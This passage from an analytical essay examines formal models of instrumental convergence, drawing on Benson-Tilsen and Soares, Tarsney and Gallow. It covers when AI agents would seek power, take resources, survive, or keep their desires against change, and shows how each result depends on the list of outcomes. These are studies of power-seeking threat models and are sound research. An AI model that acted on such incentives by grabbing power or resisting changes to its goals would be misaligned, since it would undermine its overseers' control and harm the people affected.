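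Splitting outcomes is less safe. If the list distinguishes "dead at step one" from "dead later", only going left leads to the first, so a player who wants to die at step one has to go left, and the result depends on the count again. With four distinct utilities, going right is better in 3/4 of the orbit, but splitting the immediate death further can reverse that majority.

Splitting an outcome into several versions leaves the inclusion intact as long as the second action can still lead to every version that the first can lead to. For example, if the player can die with an odd or an even score after either action, the two can be listed separately. A split based on a detail that records which action the agent took never meets this condition.

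Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could lead to the same complete description of the world, and "grand world" if they never could. He proves that in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act better than every alternative. For example, a desire can assign one value to every world in which the agent performs that act and a lower value to all other worlds. So no act is at least as good as another under every desire, and inclusion never holds in these decisions.

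Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right ones for arguments about superintelligence. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take a break, and he doesn't want to assume that preference away. This is a good reason to allow such preferences, but not to let them be arbitrarily strong. Suppose that for every outcome the first action can lead to, the second can lead to one that is worth at most δ less under the agent's goal. Then the second action is at most δ worse. For example, if a player's utilities range from 0 to 10 and the timing of his death changes them by at most 0.1, going right is at most 0.1 worse for him. (This bound follows from maximising utility and is not taken from any of the papers.) It also covers some drawbacks of having more options that Gallow mentions, such as the effort of deliberating over a longer menu. The bound doesn't depend on the count,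 but it excludes every goal under which the difference matters by more than δ.

### Taking resources from a region

One of the earliest formal models of instrumental convergence relies on inclusion. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a universe into regions. At each step, an agent allots some of its resources to each region and acts there. The resources determine which actions it can take, and actions can use up or produce resources. When the agent halts, its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region. It knows the effects of every action and follows the best feasible plan.

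Let h be a region to whose state the agent is indifferent. A *cheap lunch* in h is a plan for that region that gives back the resources it uses at every step and produces new ones at some step. (The paper's illustration, solar panels that later repay the energy spent on them, doesn't quite fit this step-by-step condition.) The main theorem has three premises:

1. The agent can carry out a cheap lunch in h with resources that its plan for the other regions leaves free.
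2. The lunch supplies everything that plan needs from outside.
3. The plan achieves more in the other regions than the agent could achieve there without any resources from h.

Every optimal plan then extracts resources from h. The agent can combine the lunch with the better plan, and because it doesn't care about h, the combination beats any plan that takes nothing from h.

The proof uses neither permutations nor probabilities over goals. More resources never rule out a plan, since the agent can leave them unused. The plans available with the lunch therefore include all those available without it, so having the lunch is at least as good as not having it. The third premise makes having it strictly better. Because the agent is indifferent between them, a stripped h and an untouched h count as the same outcome.

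If the agent cares about h, Benson-Tilsen and Soares let Δ be the most that h's state can add to or subtract from its utility. The conclusion still holds if the better plan gains more than Δ elsewhere, which is the same bound as the one with δ. Their model ignores what happens before the final state. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the same model but with utility summed over all time steps. In that version, the agent could lose up to Δ at every step, so the gain would have to exceed Δ times the number of steps to give the same guarantee.

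Splitting states is a problem again when we ask how many goals the theorem covers. If the utilities of h's states were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent would be exactly indifferent with probability zero. Its expected Δ would be 1/3 with two states and 0.98 with a hundred, so a random goal depends more on h when we describe h more finely. (These figures are not in the paper.) The theorem does not depend on the count because it makes an assumption about the goal instead. Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning. He thinks the harder cases are agents that care about humanity to some degree.

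Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a toy model for those cases. Every region holds m bits, each set to 0, 1 or a disordered X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns it into an X, or use a unit to flip a bit. It values 1s, weighted by region. If region h has weight zero and the other regions start with at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all of h's bits except perhaps one. If h has a positive weight, the agent burns or flips all but at most one of h's 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent won't leave h alone whatever it values, but their model varies only the weights. No choice of weights describes an agent that cares enough about h's original pattern to leave it alone.

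### Tarsney's four definitions of power

Tarsney's random agent is as likely to have one utility function as any permutation of it. The agent also meets two conditions that don't involve permutations: every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. Tarsney calls a ranking of situations *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

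He tests four definitions of power, all of which compare the lotteries available in two situations.

| Definition | What the more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery the other offers, with room to shift probability in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | weak |
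| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | strict |

The proofs of the first two claims don't use permutations. Under interiority, the agent can take the best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the resulting better lottery is still in the larger set. Under inclusion, no goal ranks the smaller set above the larger one, and the goals that rank one of the extra lotteries highest have positive probability.

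Permuted inclusion gives less because the extra lotteries may not change any agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so each direction has probability 1/2. The extra lower lottery doesn't affect this because only agents that would go down anyway prefer it.

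Tarsney uses inclusion to defend two familiar convergent goals, survival and acquiring information. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, and a living one can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. He calls both arguments idealised and adds that most real choices rule something out. Both arguments also depend on a list of outcomes that leaves out whether the agent is alive and what it has learned. If a world with an idle agent counts as different from the same world without one, the living agent can no longer reach every outcome the dead one could.

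Some ways of splitting outcomes break interiority without affecting inclusion. Suppose we list each outcome twice, once with a coin landing heads and once with it landing tails, and the agent can't influence the coin. The agent can't shift probability from heads to tails, so its set of lotteries has no interior and the definition gives no ranking. (One of Tarsney's examples wrongly treats an agent that can choose only between two of four outcomes as having an interior, but other examples establish the same point.) The prediction still mostly holds, because an agent would now be indifferent only if its average utility over heads and tails were the same for every original outcome, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

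A split that the agent can control is worse, because it can reverse even an absolute verdict. Take two positions in a modified Pac-Man game. (The example is not Tarsney's.)

| | Chance of ghost | Chance of cherry | Chance of apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | anything from 0.2 to 0.4 | anything from 0.1 to 0.6 | the rest |
| Second position | anything from 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.3 | the rest |

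If the outcomes are only "ghost" and "fruit", the second position is better for every goal that values them unequally, since it allows both higher and lower chances of the ghost than the first does. But if cherry and apple are separate outcomes, swapping the labels of ghost and cherry puts the second position's lotteries in the interior of the first's. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position. Among goals that value just one outcome, the first position is better for those that value the cherry or the apple, and the second is better only for the one that values the ghost.

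### Options that no definition can rank

Many pairs of situations remain unranked under all four definitions, and Tarsney proves that a better definition can't fix this, because no ranking that compares every pair is even weakly convergent. In his proof, an agent facing three outcomes chooses between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome and get an even chance of the other two, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

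Let the utilities be 1, x and 0. Striking off the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + x)/2, and raising the probability of the best gives (3 + x)/5, so the agent prefers to strike one off exactly when x is above 1/3. Permuting the utilities doesn't affect this choice. All six permutations of 10, 5 and 0 favour striking off the worst outcome, and all six of 10, 2 and 0 favour raising the probability of the best. In Tarsney's terms, an "easy to please" agent wants protection from a few bad outcomes, while a "hard to please" one wants a better chance of a few good ones. Tarsney considers only extreme goals, but for any number of outcomes.

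He also considers scoring a situation by taking the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes and averaging over all sets. Striking off scores 11/16 and raising scores 13/20. This score can rank any two situations, but the hard-to-please agents still choose raising, which scores lower.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, and because expected utility changes continuously, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. To put numbers on Tarsney's argument, suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. Suppose also that the agent's bid for power fails with probability p and then leads to the worst outcome, but success lets it bring about any outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. The bid is worth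 at least (1 − p)(1 − ε). If p is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, that is 0.891, so every agent whose alternative is worth less makes the bid, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects most such agents to be drawn to power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would require very large sacrifices. He expects convergence to be much less informative in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals have no prospect of anything close to absolute power.

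Tarsney remarks that absolute power is arguably impossible if we individuate outcomes finely enough. Suppose we distinguish outcomes by ten more yes-or-no details, each settled by an independent fair coin flip. An agent that could guarantee an apple can then give any particular version of it a probability of only 1/1,024. If the agent's goal ignores these details, power is worth as much as before. But if the goal assigns each version an independent utility drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every original outcome has an expected utility of about 1/2, so being able to choose among them is worth almost nothing.

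### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and spreads probability over her possible desires under three main constraints. The expected strength of her desire is the same for every world. Her actual desire for a world is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Learning how much she values some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for how much she values the others.

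It follows that for any two complete plans, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow's proof uses all three constraints, but a shorter argument needs only the assumption that each desire function is as likely as its mirror image, in which each world is as far below the expected value as it was above it. The mirror image reverses every preference between two plans, so neither plan is more likely to be preferred. Mirroring does not permute outcomes, and together with the identity it forms a group of only two elements.

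Several readers of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the third constraint because they thought Sia would value similar worlds similarly. The mirror argument doesn't need that constraint, so their objection doesn't affect this result.

Comparing each set of desires with its reverse also gives a small guarantee for survival. Suppose death is a single option and survival offers several. If Sia's desires make death better than every survival option, the reverse desires make it worse than all of them, so at most half of Sia's possible desires favour death. Splitting death into four screens doesn't affect this if chance picks the screen, because the player still has only one way to choose death. If he can choose the screen, the guarantee fails. Even when it holds, it guarantees no better than even odds, and it requires Sia to be as likely to have any set of desires as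 its reverse, for example to hate apples as to love them.

Gallow derives three biases that go beyond this.

To show that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance, Gallow also assumes that her desires for all worlds come from the same normal distribution. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for an even chance of two worlds and 0.5 for an even chance of four. Among three or more acts, one with a wider spread is more often the best and more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen. Splitting every world into k equally likely versions doesn't change these chances, but splitting only the worlds that one act can lead to can turn it from the most likely choice into the least likely. However the worlds are split,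 Gallow proves that Sia chooses any given one of n acts with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The probability is at most 1/2, because no act beats another more than half the time.

Sia can keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she cares only about which prize she gets, keeping her desires still lets her get anything she could get by changing them. Half of her possible desires, those that favour a, then make her indifferent between keeping and changing them, and the other half favour keeping them. If she also cares whether her desires change, keeping them can lead to two different worlds and changing them to only one. Gallow shows that she is still more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. With the same distribution for every world, the probability is 2/3, or m/(m + 1) if there are m prizes. But if she could change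 her desires in four ways that count as different worlds, the probability with two prizes would fall to 1/3.

Sia's bias towards having more choices later depends on the count. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With k equally uncertain prizes, she waits on the first day with probability (k − 1)/k. This is the orbit count for one outcome against k − 1, so the probability rises with the number of prizes, and if the first prize comes in enough versions, she is more likely to take it than to wait. Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Sia is more likely to play a round of Russian roulette than to take a safe option if the safe option ends the game and surviving the round brings another choice.

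One reader objected to comparing complete plans, because any two plans can be equally likely to be best while almost all the best plans begin by improving technology. The reader imagined an agent with a million steps to adjust a thousand numbers. Each step changes a number by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the agent has spent a step on better technology. Gallow replied that more plans might begin with the improvement but that they might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases by making the environment deterministic and keeping the number of available actions the same.

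Neither of them worked out the answer, which depends on the list of outcomes. If Sia has independent and identically distributed desires about complete histories, equally many histories begin with each first action, so improving her technology first has no advantage. If instead she cares only about the final numbers, better technology lets her get within 0.1, in every number, of any result she could have reached without it, and also go about ten times as far. So if her goal gives neighbouring results almost equal value, she loses almost nothing by improving her technology first and may gain a great deal. This holds for every such goal, not just a majority of them, but it doesn't cover goals about the route she takes.

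The table below compares these claims. "Holds" in the fourth column means that the claim doesn't depend on which outcomes one may permute.

| Claim | After splitting | After merging | With another group | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action that includes another is at least as good | holds if it can reach every new version the other can | holds | holds | allows ties |
| It is at most δ worse | holds if it can reach a version worth at most δ less | holds | holds | limits what goals may care about |
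| An indifferent agent takes useful resources (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) | holds while the agent stays indifferent | holds if the merged list can still express the goal | holds | omits agents that care about the region |
| Interiority (Tarsney) | can fail or reverse | holds if two outcomes remain | holds | few real choices qualify |
| Permuted inclusion and interiority (Tarsney) | can fail or reverse | can fail or reverse | fails without the right permutations | ranks more choices but predicts less |
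| Near-absolute power is worth almost as much as the best outcome | holds for details the agent controls | holds | holds | depends on risks and alternatives |
| A single option beats several for at most half of random goals | holds if chance settles the new details | holds | holds, given mirror symmetry | never better than even odds |
| The sizes of the three biases (Gallow) | can reverse | can shrink or reverse | can change | need similar distributions for all worlds |
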